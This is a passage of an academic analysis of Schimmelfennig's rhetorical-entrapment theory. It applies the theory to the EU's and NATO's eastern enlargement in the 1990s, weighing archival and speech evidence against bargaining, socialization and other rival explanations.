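Schimmelfennig doesn't claim that talk of values binds governments everywhere. In *From association to membership*, the part of his 2003 book that deals with rhetorical action, he applies the mechanism to both clubs. Taken together, the 2001 article and the book make it depend on these conditions:

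- The members form a community with values of its own, and they care about belonging to it. A worldwide technical body gives advocates much less to appeal to.
- They deal with one another often and expect to go on doing so. Frequent contact makes inconsistencies easier to spot, and a long future together makes a damaged reputation more expensive.
- They have publicly endorsed the values, whether or not they believed in them.
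- The values are clear and consistent with one another, and the members have applied them in earlier cases.
- The dispute concerns what the community is, as decisions about membership do. Governments can haggle over fishing quotas without embarrassment.
- The candidate meets the standard, and at least some of its advocates are credible.

Shaming also has to be necessary for admission. If interests and bargaining power would have led to admission anyway, the speeches may have accompanied the decision without causing it.

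Most of these conditions are a matter of degree. Together they could be called community strength, meaning how clear and consistent a club's values are, how committed its members are to them, and how far those values apply to the matter in dispute. If members no longer agree on liberal democracy, as many observers fear is the case in today's liberal order, the same appeals should have less effect.

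Rhetorical action may not be enough even in a strong community. NATO's members had professed liberal principles since 1949, and enlargement was clearly a question of who belonged. Yet Schimmelfennig concluded in his report on the alliance that rhetorical action, although present throughout, could not explain the outcome by itself. It failed to persuade opponents in the American bureaucracy or among the allies, and much of the outcome was due to American leadership and bargaining power. He claims more for rhetorical action in the EU, where no member could lead in the same way.

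### An illustration of the small steps

The size of the steps matters as much as the force of the arguments. In the earlier example with invented numbers, full membership for the candidate left each brakeman 3 units worse off than association. Suppose that nobody compensates a brakeman, and that refusing at the outset would leave it only 1 unit worse off, through lost standing. If asked to accept full membership all at once, it would refuse, because losing 1 unit is better than losing 3.

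Advocates could divide the package into four decisions. These numbers are invented too.

| Decision | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing | Total cost so far if the brakeman accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare sympathy with the aim | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Promise membership on conditions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Open accession talks | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ratify the treaty | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each acceptance makes later refusal more damaging because it gives the advocates something new to quote. At every decision, a brakeman loses less by accepting than by refusing. If it considers only the decision in front of it, it accepts all four and loses 3, whereas it would have lost only 1 by refusing at the start.

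An economist would object that governments can look ahead. A brakeman can work backwards from the last decision, where it would ratify because ratifying costs 1 and refusing costs 2. When it decides on opening talks, it therefore expects accepting to cost 1 now and 1 later, against 1.5 for refusing, so it will refuse. When it considers the promise, it expects to pay 0.5 now and 1.5 later for backing out of the talks, against 1 for refusing now, so it will refuse the promise too. It will also refuse the declaration of sympathy, which would cost 0.5 now and 1 later, against 1 for refusing. On these numbers, a brakeman that can foresee every step is never entrapped.

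Governments seldom can. If the brakeman thinks each decision has only a 30 percent chance of leading to the next, its expected loss from going along is about 0.77 at the declaration, 0.89 at the promise, 1.3 at the opening of talks and 1 at ratification. Refusing would bring a larger loss at each stage, so a far-sighted but doubtful brakeman accepts every time. If it thought the chance was above 50 percent, it would refuse the declaration. At around 40 percent, it would declare its sympathy and then refuse to make a promise.

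A government that discounts the future, giving a later loss only 30 percent of the weight of a present one, would make the same choices. This is a very steep discount for decisions two or three years apart, but perhaps not for a minister who expects to be out of office by then. Schimmelfennig's account gives some support for both explanations. He thinks the brakemen found it easier to consent because the early commitments were symbolic and they didn't expect to have to honour them for a long time.

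A brakeman should learn from experience, however. If the promise leads to a proposal for talks, the brakeman has reason to think that the talks will lead to a treaty. Once it puts that chance at 60 percent, it expects to lose 1.6 by opening talks and 1.5 by refusing, so it will refuse. The loss from refusing therefore has to rise quickly to entrap a government that learns. If that loss were 2.5, the brakeman would accept talks even if it were certain that it would have to ratify.

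The example also assumes that one refusal settles the matter, but the candidates could ask again at the next summit. If the brakeman lost 1 each time, three refusals would be as bad for it as accepting the whole package, and a government that foresaw this might as well agree at once. So the case for entrapment depends partly on whether the brakemen thought in 1993 that the promise would lead to membership, and whether they thought a refusal would be final.

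### Explanations that rely on belief

The NATO report compares rhetorical action with four other ways governments might decide, and Schimmelfennig lists what one should observe under each. The table gives the main differences.

| What guides governments | Candidates' reason for applying | Discussion among members | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | an automatic reaction to the end of the Cold War | little conflict, handled by routine | more routine |
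| Internalised norms | identification with the western community | little conflict, firm commitment to democracies | follow once new candidates have absorbed the norms |
| Persuasion | open, possibly disputed | an honest search for the right policy, ending in agreement | build on that agreement |
| Rhetorical action | their own security | values used to serve interests, opponents shamed | start again, need new shaming |
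| Bargaining power | their own security | conflict over terms, threats and promises | start again, depend on power |

The second row describes NATO as something like a school. The alliance teaches its norms to the candidates and admits those that have learned them best. On this account, learning has to come before admission, and a candidate should want to join more as it becomes more liberal.

The candidates' early behaviour doesn't fit this very well. On a visit to the United States in February 1990, Havel suggested dissolving NATO, hoping for a security organisation that would cover the whole continent. In Hungary every party favoured neutrality before the free elections that spring. The Central Europeans turned to NATO in 1991, after the Soviet crackdown in the Baltic republics, the attempted coup in Moscow and the outbreak of war in Yugoslavia. Albania, Romania before 1996 and Slovakia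 before 1998 were as keen to join as the stable democracies. This suggests that the candidates sought membership out of fear. It explains less well why NATO admitted them, and the alliance may still have chosen the candidates that had best learned its norms. The choice of the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland fits that idea, but the postponement of Slovenia does not.

The term socialization covers more than one result of teaching. In *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, Checkel (2005) introduces a collection of studies on how European institutions change the people and governments that take part in them. He wants to identify the mechanisms that lead to "the internalization of new roles or interests". In thin socialization, a diplomat learns how a member state is supposed to talk and behave, and acts that way without necessarily liking it. In thick socialization, the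 diplomat comes to believe that the norms are right.

Before a country joins, thick socialization, thin socialization and a calculated response to conditionality are very hard to tell apart, because the candidate passes the same laws in every case. The differences should appear after accession, when the organization has already granted its biggest reward. A government that only wanted the reward can then stop complying if that serves its interests. One that is playing a role (thin socialization) will probably keep complying as long as its partners expect it to, and one that believes in the norms (thick socialization) should continue even without monitoring. Entrapment differs from both kinds of socialization because the government learns only that it is better off not voicing its objections.

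Sincere belief may also explain the incumbents' behaviour. The political scientist Ulrich Sedelmeier argues that EC policymakers committed themselves through their own statements to a responsibility for the eastern countries, and that many of them, especially in the Commission, meant what they said. Schimmelfennig's theory allows for sincere policymakers, since some governments in it feel real shame, but its result doesn't depend on them. If Sedelmeier is right, officials should give much the same reasons in internal papers as in speeches, and some should press for enlargement before anyone shames them and without a national interest in it.

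Sjursen (2002), in *Why Expand?*, examines the reasons people gave to mobilise support for enlargement. She distinguishes pragmatic reasons, based on usefulness, from ethical-political reasons, based on a particular community's idea of itself, and moral reasons, which should hold for anyone. She concludes that ethical-political reasons were especially important for Central and Eastern Europe, and that they show a sense of "kinship-based duty". The 2001 working-paper version bases this approach on Max Weber's view of legitimacy and Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, in which people try to reach agreement through reasons that others can accept.

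If members feel a duty of kinship, they should favour candidates that seem part of the family over equally democratic ones that don't, and they should talk about shared history and a divided continent more than about human rights. A commitment to liberal democracy does not imply either. Sjursen's own later work gives the kinship explanation only partial support. *Enlargement in Perspective* compared the EU's reasons for past and present enlargements and found some signs of a distinctive European identity but a stronger influence from universal principles.

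Appeals to kinship are also easy to make for selfish reasons. Nearly all the post-communist governments spoke of a "return to Europe", and so did a party delegation from Georgia. Candidates tended to add that the next state to the east was not really European. A scholar who finds such language can show that speakers expected it to work. This suggests that some listeners felt the tie, but the speeches alone can't show how many did, or how strongly.

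### Promises and pressure

Fierke and Wiener start from the language of the Cold War. A promise is a speech act, meaning that saying it does something, as saying "I do" at a wedding helps to make a marriage. Its effect depends on the context, so its meaning can change when the context changes. Their example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which states from both blocs promised, among other things, to respect human rights.

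Dissidents first used the promise against the eastern governments. The Workers' Defence Committee in Poland and Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia pointed to the difference between what their rulers had signed and how those rulers treated people. Western governments encouraged the dissidents. In 1983 Lord Carrington, a former British foreign secretary, wrote that the West had "a historical duty" to uphold the eastern peoples' right to freedom. This committed the West to very little at the time, because the Iron Curtain was still in place. After 1989 some of the same dissidents were running governments, and they used this method on the West. Havel reminded NATO in 1991 that it had encouraged people like him for years, and said this gave it a tremendous responsibility.

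According to Fierke and Wiener, the old promise had by then become a threat in two ways. If the West did nothing, reformers in the East might lose support to nationalists, and instability could spread. Doing nothing would also make it hard for the EC and NATO to keep seeing themselves as the winners of a struggle for freedom. NATO had a further problem because it had encouraged the candidates but also promised Russia a genuine partnership. It launched the Partnership for Peace partly to put off a decision. Poland's defence minister cited the programme as the best route to membership.

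This account can help explain NATO's enlargement, which an explanation based on EU treaties can't. NATO had no body of rules that committed it to widening, yet it enlarged at about the same time as the EU, so a wider set of western commitments may have affected both organizations. If so, candidates should have quoted particular past statements to both, and existing members should have worried publicly about what a refusal would imply about the West. The account is weaker on why the West had to offer membership. The Final Act did not promise anyone a place in the EC or NATO. Western governments could have tried to honour it with generous aid instead, and Fierke and Wiener note that they gave nothing like the Marshall Plan.

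Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, think researchers should treat rhetoric as a form of coercion rather than look for persuasion. They consider looking for persuasion a problem in both theory and method, understandably, since nobody can observe whether a minister has privately changed their mind. In their simplified model, an opponent loses when it has no reply left that the relevant audience would accept, whatever the opponent believes. To test this, one would follow the public exchange and check whether the opponent ran out of usable answers before it gave way.

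This is close to Schimmelfennig's idea of silencing, but it emphasizes the audience. In the EU's case, the audience must have consisted mainly of other governments, the Commission, the European Parliament and the candidates' own leaders, since most voters were lukewarm or paying no attention. Such a small audience can still damage a government that has to work with it every week, but it might have much less effect on a government that cared mainly about opinion at home.

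### Where the shared values come from

Critics charge that entrapment theory assumes a community whose members have already endorsed certain values, and explains only how they can use those values against one another. Fierke and Wiener object that pointing to the EU's rules doesn't explain why the rules should override other interests. Thomas makes a related complaint, that Schimmelfennig treats "European" and "liberal democratic" as permanently equivalent.

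Schimmelfennig traces the rhetoric to the years after the Second World War, when supporters of integration presented a union of democracies as the way to keep peace among its members and to resist totalitarianism. The federalist congresses of the late 1940s accepted a western union only as a core that the rest of Europe would later join. This history explains where the words came from, but not why they acquired enough authority to embarrass a French president some forty years later. Fierke and Wiener answer that western institutions defined themselves against the communist East. But that opponent had vanished by the time the values were supposed to bind. They reply that, with so much else uncertain, past promises were among the few stable things the two organisations had.

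A theory about how commitments bind governments doesn't have to explain where the commitments came from, just as a theory of bargaining can take governments' economic interests as given. But the omission becomes a serious problem when researchers use the theory to make predictions. If the only evidence that a community is strong is that its members gave way, the explanation is circular. Researchers need to judge the community's strength beforehand, from treaties, earlier admissions and how members justified earlier refusals.

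The gap also gives the brakemen another way to escape entrapment. The working standard for membership changed between the late 1950s and the 1970s without a treaty amendment, so it could change again, and governments that are unable to reject the standard might gradually make it stricter. Fierke and Wiener noticed something like this in the 1990s. The EU required candidates to respect and protect their minorities, a condition that did not appear explicitly in the body of law that the existing members had themselves accepted. The condition was hard to object to because it fitted liberal principles, and it gave reluctant members another respectable reason to wait.

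## Documents and speeches on the EU's decision, 1989–1998

Governments negotiated enlargement in private, so most of the evidence about their reasons comes from their public statements and their silences. Schimmelfennig, writing before the archives opened, worked from summit conclusions, speeches, press statements and the reports of *Europe*, a Brussels news bulletin, and added memoirs, other scholars' studies and an interview with a member of a commissioner's staff. His argument depends on the order of events, in which somebody reminds the governments of their principles and the reluctant ones then let a step towards enlargement pass without objecting.

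### Speeches and trade talks, 1989–1991

In December 1989, a month after the Berlin Wall opened, the EC's leaders met in Strasbourg and declared that the Community's path lay "not in withdrawal but in openness and cooperation". They said their objective was still to overcome the divisions of Europe. They had made similar statements at Rhodes a year earlier, when those divisions looked permanent. None of these declarations mentioned membership, but the new governments in Central and Eastern Europe treated them as a promise of it. A minister who rejected that interpretation would have had to explain how else he meant to overcome Europe's division.

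The candidates also argued from precedent. In 1990 the Hungarian minister Kodolányi said that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal as a political settlement and should now do something similar. That precedent was less generous than he suggested, because France and Ireland had made demands over fish. Poland's chief negotiator, Olechowski, complained in March 1991 that a "technocratic approach" was not enough for talks with a historic goal. Critics in the region called the EC's trade offer an "economic Yalta", after the 1945 conference at which many Poles believe the West abandoned their country.

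Margaret Thatcher made the charge of inconsistency most bluntly. In her Aspen speech of August 1990, she said that the EC could not call these countries part of Europe and then be "so exclusive that we won't admit them". She also said that they had not thrown off central control at home only to meet it again in the Community. This weakened her case, because opponents could treat her argument as part of her quarrel with Brussels. Richard von Weizsäcker, the German president, was harder to dismiss. At Bruges that September, he recalled the Community's founders and said that Europe again had to choose between integration and a return to nationalism and authoritarian rule.

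German leaders may well have meant this. Wielopolska (2013), in *Causes and consequences of ambivalence in Germany’s policy towards the Eastern enlargement*, traces German support for enlargement to national identity and a particular view of the country's history, although she finds the policy itself ambivalent. A sincere argument still counts as rhetorical action if it also serves the speaker's interests, as Germany's did.

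In August 1991, during the attempted coup in Moscow, Jacques Delors said it was no good making "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and then opposing trade concessions on Monday. Within three weeks the association talks were close to collapse because Portugal, France and Spain were blocking concessions on textiles, beef and steel. Leon Brittan, a commissioner, warned that the blockage could damage the Community's credibility. Willy De Clercq, who chaired the European Parliament's committee on external economic relations, said he would have expected the Community to treat the candidates "as European".

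The EC signed the first agreements that December. This looks like a partial success for shaming, because the terms still made exceptions for the goods that the candidates were best at producing. The coup could also explain the signing, since it had just reminded every government of what could go wrong in the East. The shaming and the coup came within weeks of each other, and the public record isn't enough to separate their effects.

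### Mitterrand's awkward position

The best evidence that a reluctant leader felt trapped concerns François Mitterrand. His adviser Hubert Védrine wrote in his memoirs that the president considered himself in a morally awkward position as long as he resisted pressure for enlargement from Germany and the candidates. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that declared its support for their membership, but it kept obstructing any official commitment by the EC. Even so, the Hungarian prime minister, József Antall, could now tell the press, "I have confidence in the French President's word." The French government later softened its position further because others were accusing it of being the main obstacle and it feared losing sympathy in Central and Eastern Europe.

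This is very close to what the theory predicts, since a reluctant government made a small commitment and somebody immediately quoted it. The evidence has weaknesses, though. Védrine published his memoirs in 1996, when the EU had already promised membership, and an adviser has reason to present a late concession as a matter of conscience. Germany was also France's most important partner, so pressure from Bonn might have been enough without any shame. The fear of losing sympathy in Warsaw and Budapest was partly a fear of losing influence there, where Germany was already far ahead commercially. Schimmelfennig's mechanism relies mainly on a government's reputation among fellow members, but here France was worried about its reputation among outsiders.

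A French Sénat report from the 1993–94 session describes how the candidates reacted to France's earlier policy. France had proposed a European confederation and had suggested that the candidates cooperate with one another before considering joining the Union. The candidates saw both proposals mainly as ways to delay their accession and their move toward NATO. According to the senators, the French attitude became more flexible in 1993. Elections that March had brought in a new government under Édouard Balladur, so the change may have come from new ministers with different views rather than from entrapment, which is supposed to work on governments whose views stay the same.

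Mitterrand remained president, however, and doesn't seem to have changed his mind. *Franciaország és Közép-Európa*, a Hungarian study of French policy, describes him as left alone with his idea of a confederation and speaking with disillusion at a summit in October 1993, less than four months after Copenhagen. His disillusion fits entrapment theory, which predicts that leaders give way and still regret the outcome, but it would also fit a leader who had simply run out of allies.

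### A preamble, a report and a promise

The Commission pushed enlargement forward partly through the wording of the documents it drafted. The member governments wanted the association agreements to describe membership only as the candidates' own aim. In the draft preamble, the Commission went beyond its instructions and added that "in the view of the parties these agreements will help this objective". The parties included the Community, so the sentence implied that the members hoped the candidates would succeed, but no government formally objected.

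A preamble creates few obligations, and governments that had just been fighting over beef had reason to save their objections for provisions that cost money. But French senators were soon treating the preamble's reference to accession as important, although their own government had conceded it reluctantly. Another Sénat report, from the 1992–93 session, lists it among the essential elements of the agreements.

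In June 1992 the Commission presented a longer argument to the Lisbon summit. It wrote that the Community "has never been a closed club" and could not now refuse its responsibilities to the continent, and it treated accession as though the members had already agreed to it. The leaders attached this report to their conclusions. In the text they negotiated themselves, they endorsed the principle that the Union was open to European states that met its conditions, but they still described accession as something the candidates "seek". They barely discussed the report in Edinburgh that December. According to Alan Mayhew, whose 1998 book Schimmelfennig follows here, the governments hardly discussed the goal of enlargement, and certainly didn't dispute it, in the many hours of meetings before Copenhagen.

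Schimmelfennig takes this as a sign that silencing had worked, but governments busy with other matters could easily have let through a promise that had no date. They were still trying to bring the Maastricht treaty into force, and a Bundestag paper on the period records that Danish voters accepted it only at their second referendum, on 18 May 1993. According to CVCE's *Der Europäische Rat von Kopenhagen (21. und 22. Juni 1993)*, the leaders at the summit also commissioned a report on growth and employment and confirmed that Austria, Finland, Sweden and Norway would join in 1995. Denmark, one of the drivers, chaired the Council in the first half of 1993, which helps to explain how the promise got onto the agenda but not why none of the nine brakemen insisted on removing it.

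The promise was also weaker in German than in English. In the English text, the candidates "shall become members". In the German version, the European Council's *Schlussfolgerungen des Vorsitzes* (1993), they "werden können" (can become members), and accession can take place once they meet the conditions. A cautious government could tell its farmers that it had agreed only to the possibility of membership, while the candidates could cite the English text as a firm promise.

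### Agreement on the goal, quarrels over everything else

Mayhew noticed that at several summits the leaders disagreed little about accession itself but struggled to agree on minor trade concessions. A dispute over safeguard clauses held up Bulgaria's interim trade agreement for more than half a year. In October 1993, only four months after the Copenhagen promise, the European Parliament complained that the delay was undermining the Community's credibility in Eastern Europe. Schimmelfennig regards the contrast between the talks on accession and on trade as a sign of entrapment. But governments would have behaved the same way if they had agreed to something distant while defending their producers.

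The next steps looked administrative. In 1994 the governments worked out a strategy to prepare the candidates for membership. At Madrid in December 1995 they asked the Commission to speed up its opinions on the applicants so that talks could begin after the 1996–97 conference on treaty reform. The advocates presented each step as following logically from the one before, so a government that wanted to stop the process would have had to reopen a settled question.

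That treaty conference ended in Amsterdam without deciding the most important institutional questions. In September 1997 Belgium, France and Italy responded with a declaration, to be included in the new treaty, that stronger institutions were an "indispensable condition of enlargement". This was the closest the brakemen came to opposing enlargement in public. The signatories took care to dispel any suspicion that they wanted to block it, and other states hesitated to sign because doing so might make them look like enemies of the candidates.

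This is better evidence of entrapment than the silence before Copenhagen, because these governments had a complaint, and their concern about how it would look affected whether and how they voiced it. However, the account of their hesitation comes from a news report, and journalists are sometimes wrong about why diplomats hesitate.

The same declaration can also be read as a demand for something in return for enlargement. Looking back on the 1990s, Hughes argues in *Gearing Up For EU Enlargement to Ukraine* that French unease about Germany's weight, together with a general worry about doubling the membership, drove the push for the Maastricht, Amsterdam and Nice treaties. That push produced the euro, the Schengen area of open borders and more majority voting. If she is right, closer integration compensated France, which had little reason to oppose enlargement openly while it was getting what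 it wanted. Schimmelfennig looks mainly for financial side payments, so he could miss this kind.

The dates only partly support Hughes. The leaders negotiated Maastricht before they had promised membership to any country in the East, and Amsterdam disappointed the governments that wanted this kind of compensation. Those governments still agreed to open accession talks in March 1998. A bargaining explanation therefore has to assume that they agreed because they were confident their veto over the accession treaties would secure later reforms.

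### Five candidates or ten

In July 1997 the Commission recommended opening talks with five of the ten candidates. It presented its opinions as a neutral application of the Copenhagen criteria that left no room for political or strategic judgement. Most northern and southern members were dissatisfied, mainly because their neighbours were missing from the list. Denmark and Sweden were the strongest supporters of the Baltic states, of which only Estonia was on the list. France, Greece and Italy supported Bulgaria and Romania.

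Denmark, Italy and Sweden did not mention their regional preferences when they tried to change the proposal. They argued that the EU should start with all ten candidates at once, because a smaller group would create a new division of Europe and discourage democrats in the countries left out. Lamberto Dini, the Italian foreign minister, spoke of the EU's responsibilities to the countries it was excluding, and his Danish counterpart warned against new frontiers. This is an almost pure case of rhetorical action, since all three governments appealed to an impartial principle that supported the result each wanted for its own region.

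The political scientist Lykke Friis concluded that Italy and the Scandinavian countries gained support for their argument because it seemed more legitimate, not because they had much bargaining power. It fitted the EU's picture of itself as a club for all Europeans. In the end the leaders formally opened the accession process for all ten countries but began negotiations with only the five the Commission had chosen.

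The coalition's success was therefore mostly ceremonial. Its opponents also had a respectable principle, that each candidate should advance on its merits, and the candidates' records mostly supported the Commission's choice. When both sides can appeal to the organization's values, shaming doesn't work very well on either, and a compromise is likely. The drivers had won earlier disputes partly because nobody could give an equally respectable reason to keep democracies out for good.

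Italy's behaviour also shows how much the shared values allowed member states to do. In July it wanted talks with all ten candidates, and in September it signed the declaration that made enlargement wait for reform. Nobody could accuse it of opposing enlargement on either occasion, but the two demands together would have produced a larger enlargement at a later date, which suited Italy as a brakeman.

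### What silence can prove

Thomas could treat the silence of France and West Germany about the Birkelbach report as evidence because he could show that they would otherwise have objected. The report stood in the way of their wish to admit Spain, and both had readily criticised the parliamentary assembly when it claimed authority on other occasions. He could also check the records of closed meetings. Two years later Italy circulated a memorandum based on the same principle of democratic membership. France and West Germany doubted its practical consequences but did not challenge the principle.

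Some of this evidence is available for the 1990s. The brakemen resisted any mention of membership in 1990 and 1991, so they were able to object. Schimmelfennig acknowledges that he did not have the minutes, and the steps he interprets as signs of entrapment can also be interpreted as bargaining.

| Event | If the brakemen felt trapped | If they were guarding their interests |
|---|---|---|
| No objection to the preamble, 1991 | an objection would have contradicted Strasbourg | a preamble cost them nothing |
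| French treaties with three candidates, 1991 | Mitterrand gave way to moral pressure | France wanted influence in the region |
| Little debate before Copenhagen, 1993 | opponents had no respectable argument left | the promise had conditions, no date and a later veto |
| Declaration on reform, 1997 | the signatories feared looking like opponents | the signatories named their price |
| Talks begin before reform, 1998 | earlier promises left no way back | governments expected to settle the terms before ratifying |

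Moravcsik and Vachudova offer a simpler interpretation of the whole sequence, in which most governments kept quiet because they expected to gain from enlargement. That is plausible for Belgium and the Netherlands, which had little at stake. It is less plausible for Spain and Portugal, which soon disputed the Commission's claim that the EU could pay for enlargement within its existing budget. Their agreement to the 1993 promise is easier to explain by how little it required of them at the time than by any expected gain. That explanation is weaker for 1998, when accession was closer and the Commission had published its plans for farm and regional spending.

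Some ministers may also have changed their minds. Sedelmeier recalls in *Eastern enlargement* that academics at the time broadly agreed that integrating the eastern countries and eventually admitting them was the way to avert instability if their reforms failed. A minister who had heard this from every adviser might have stopped objecting because he believed it, and the summit conclusions would not show whether he had been persuaded or embarrassed.

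Orsun (2010), in *Book Review*, discusses Schimmelfennig's 2003 book alongside other explanations that would fit the same silence. One is Ainius Lasas's theory of collective guilt, which holds that western leaders wanted to make amends for the Munich agreement of 1938, the Nazi–Soviet pact of 1939 and the conferences at Yalta and Potsdam in 1945. Guilt would fit Védrine's description of Mitterrand quite well. However, guilt and entrapment should lead ministers to write different things in private, because a guilty minister wants to do what is right, while a trapped one only wants to avoid looking bad.

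Orsun also responds to another reviewer, Renato Mariani, who complains that Schimmelfennig doesn't specify when rhetorical action will succeed. Orsun replies that entrapment will not happen if the brakemen resist the appeal. This defence is unhelpful, because it counts every government that gives way as trapped and every government that holds out as an exception. The theory needs independent evidence of what the brakemen thought.

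Silence alone is weak evidence of entrapment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the brakemen are equally likely to have felt trapped or to have seen the promise as a small burden. Suppose also that trapped governments would keep quiet 90 percent of the time, and the others 80 percent of the time. Observing silence should then raise the probability of entrapment from 50 percent to about 53. Now suppose that a trapped government's private papers would contain worries about its reputation 60 percent of the time, against 10 percent for the other kind of government. Finding such worries would raise the probability to about 87 percent, and a thorough search that found none would lower it to about 33.

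### What the archives have added so far

Scholars can now read many of the files that Schimmelfennig could not. The Jacques Delors Institute (2016) has opened 2,000 files from Delors's ten years as Commission president, which researchers can consult at seven places in Europe. Historians already cite the papers of Mitterrand's staff in the French national archives. In *Deutsche Außenpolitik im Jahre 1993*, Miard-Delacroix, Wirsching and Creuzberger introduce an edition of 409 German foreign ministry documents from the year of the Copenhagen promise. In its *Vorwort*, the Institut für Zeitgeschichte thanks the Chancellery for releasing records of conversations for the edition.

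The wars in the former Yugoslavia take up more of the German ministry's files for 1993 than any other subject. This somewhat supports the view that ministers were thinking about security when they promised membership. But Germany already favoured enlargement, so its concern about security can't explain why the reluctant member states agreed.

Historians have been slow to use documents and speeches to study the EU's eastern enlargement. Ludlow (2016) observes that much of the American-centred literature on the end of the Cold War covers European integration only briefly and tends to portray Helmut Kohl's partners as frightened obstacles to German unity. The 2023 collection *Eastern Enlargement or an All-European Transformation?* includes studies of the Slovenian parliament and a Czech election campaign, but these concern the candidates' politics more than the existing members' motives.

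Thomas argues in *The Limits of Europe* that the values leaders share at a particular time, rather than their policy preferences, shape the Community's decisions on enlargement. This supports the general idea that norms matter. But governments can follow a shared norm about eligibility willingly, and the entrapment account requires that some did so unwillingly. In his earlier article, Thomas relied on archives mainly for the 1950s and 1960s and described primary sources for more recent periods as very limited.

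Historians do not appear to have shown from the newly opened files that any leader consented in 1993 to protect his reputation. Védrine's memoir is still the closest evidence of this. The briefing notes that officials in Paris, Madrid, Lisbon and Athens wrote for their ministers before Copenhagen are most likely to settle the matter. If officials advised a minister not to object because Portugal would look selfish, that would be strong evidence of entrapment. If they advised that the promise bound nobody, or that more regional aid would follow, that would favour the bargaining explanation. Delors's files could show whether the Commission added its sentence to the preamble to commit the members, but probably not why Portugal accepted it.

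## Archives and memoirs on NATO's decision, 1993–1999

NATO's decision is easier to study than the EU's because researchers can already read some declassified papers from the US government, which led it. *Not Whether But When*, James Goldgeier's 1999 book on the decision, draws on interviews with American officials. Schimmelfennig interviewed officials and analysts in Washington, Bonn and Brussels the same year, and American archives have since released White House staff papers. Unlike the EU, NATO had a member strong enough to lead, so the reluctant allies may simply have followed the United States.

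### From refusal to "when and how"

When Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland raised the subject of NATO membership in the spring of 1991, the alliance signalled that they should not apply. It later offered them a consultation forum without a security guarantee. At the beginning of 1993, the allies' ambassadors still agreed that membership was not on the agenda.

Volker Rühe, who became Germany's defence minister in 1992, was the first minister to break ranks on NATO enlargement. He had known Polish dissidents long before 1989 and believed that Germany had a special responsibility for Poland. His ministry also wanted Germany to stop being the alliance's frontline state. In a London speech in March 1993, Rühe said he could not see "one good reason" to keep future EU members out of NATO. Foreign minister Klaus Kinkel, who worried about isolating Russia, thought him "too brash", and Chancellor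 Helmut Kohl leaned towards Kinkel's view. Rühe, who was also driven by personal ambition, couldn't make enlargement German policy without Kohl's support.

Havel and Wałęsa each met President Bill Clinton in April 1993, when they came to Washington for the opening of the Holocaust Memorial Museum. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, remembered that their passion impressed the president, who was "inclined to think positively toward expansion from that day on". This is the closest the NATO record comes to showing a moral appeal changing a leader's mind. But Lake himself favoured enlargement, and the appeal suited a foreign policy that he and his staff had already spent months designing around the spread of democracy. They hoped this policy would bring conservative Democrats back to the party and answer critics who said that Clinton had no foreign policy.

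Other Americans supported enlargement for different reasons. Republican senators wanted to consolidate the victory in the Cold War, keep the United States in charge of European security and protect Central Europe from a possible Russian revival. Richard Holbrooke, the ambassador to Germany, and three analysts at the RAND research institute worried about instability on Germany's eastern border or about Germany acting there alone. Zbigniew Brzezinski and Madeleine Albright were born in the region. Schimmelfennig concludes that these people never formed a network with shared beliefs, so no single motive can explain American policy.

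In 1993 supporters of enlargement were a small minority. Almost nobody at the Pentagon agreed with them, and Jenonne Walker, who chaired the group of officials preparing the next NATO summit, openly opposed enlargement although she worked for Lake. In October the agencies compromised on the Partnership for Peace and a statement that NATO was open in principle to new members. Defence Secretary Les Aspin proposed the partnership to his NATO colleagues at Travemünde in Germany on 20 October, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Beyond the Partnership for Peace*. Opponents of enlargement considered the statement about openness harmless, while supporters of enlargement considered it a commitment.

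The candidates were by then more frightened of Russia, where President Boris Yeltsin had sent tanks against parliament that month. In *Extending NATO Eastward*, the alliance's spokesman, Shea (1993), gave the Central Europeans' fear of a reversal in Moscow as one reason why NATO urgently had to clarify whether, when and how it would enlarge. Wałęsa called the Partnership for Peace "Yalta II". Havel made the same comparison more politely when Clinton visited Prague in January 1994, saying he hoped the city would symbolise Europe's unity as Yalta had symbolised its division.

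On that visit Clinton said the question was "no longer whether NATO will take on new members but when and how". Lake and his staff had added the sentence, which was not in the president's prepared talking points. Sceptics in the administration dismissed it as rhetoric, and supporters later quoted it to them as proof of the president's commitment. This resembles the small steps of entrapment, but it happened inside one government, and the sentence mattered because Clinton could give the sceptics orders.

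### What the secret papers contain

Holbrooke returned to Washington as an assistant secretary of state in September 1994. He told officials from several agencies that the president's policy was to enlarge NATO and that they needed to carry it out. When Pentagon officials objected, he accused them of disloyalty to the president, without needing to accuse them of betraying Poland.

A month later Lake sent the secretaries of state and defence, among others, the *NSC Staff Paper on NATO Expansion* (1994), written by the staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office. The staff gave themselves less than two months to settle the American rationale, consult the allies and prepare an initiative for NATO's ministers in December. They wanted to "project stability eastward" and support democratic reform. They also described enlargement as insurance against Russia, but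 wrote that this rationale "will be kept in the background only, rarely articulated". A second paper, *European Security Architecture, NATO Expansion and Russia*, followed on 22 December, a day after a discussion with Clinton. In it, Vershbow, Burns and colleagues (1994) again advised against emphasising the hedge against Russia in public.

These papers confirm that American officials had a security motive they meant to play down. They support rhetorical action less than one might expect, because the theory is about hiding selfish motives from fellow members, whereas the White House staff were mainly trying not to provoke Russia. The staff also gave stability and democratic reform as their main reasons for enlargement in a secret document. This is some evidence that they believed it, although they were still trying to win over a sceptical Pentagon.

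The October paper does not argue that the United States owed the candidates membership, or express concern about how a refusal would look to them. It comes closest when it says that Washington should not "consign" Ukraine and the Baltic states to a grey zone or a Russian sphere of influence, which may be a moral concern or a strategic one.

Officials rarely write down electoral motives, so their absence from these papers proves little. In 1992 Clinton won 12 of the 14 states with the largest populations of East European descent, and those states supplied more than half of his electoral votes. He first presented his NATO policy to an American audience in Milwaukee, where many such voters lived. During his 1996 re-election campaign he announced in Detroit, which has a heavily Polish suburb, that new members would join in 1999. But Charles Kupchan, who worked at the National Security Council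 in 1993, agreed with enlargement's supporters that the policy did not come from domestic politics, although he opposed enlargement and had little reason to protect them.

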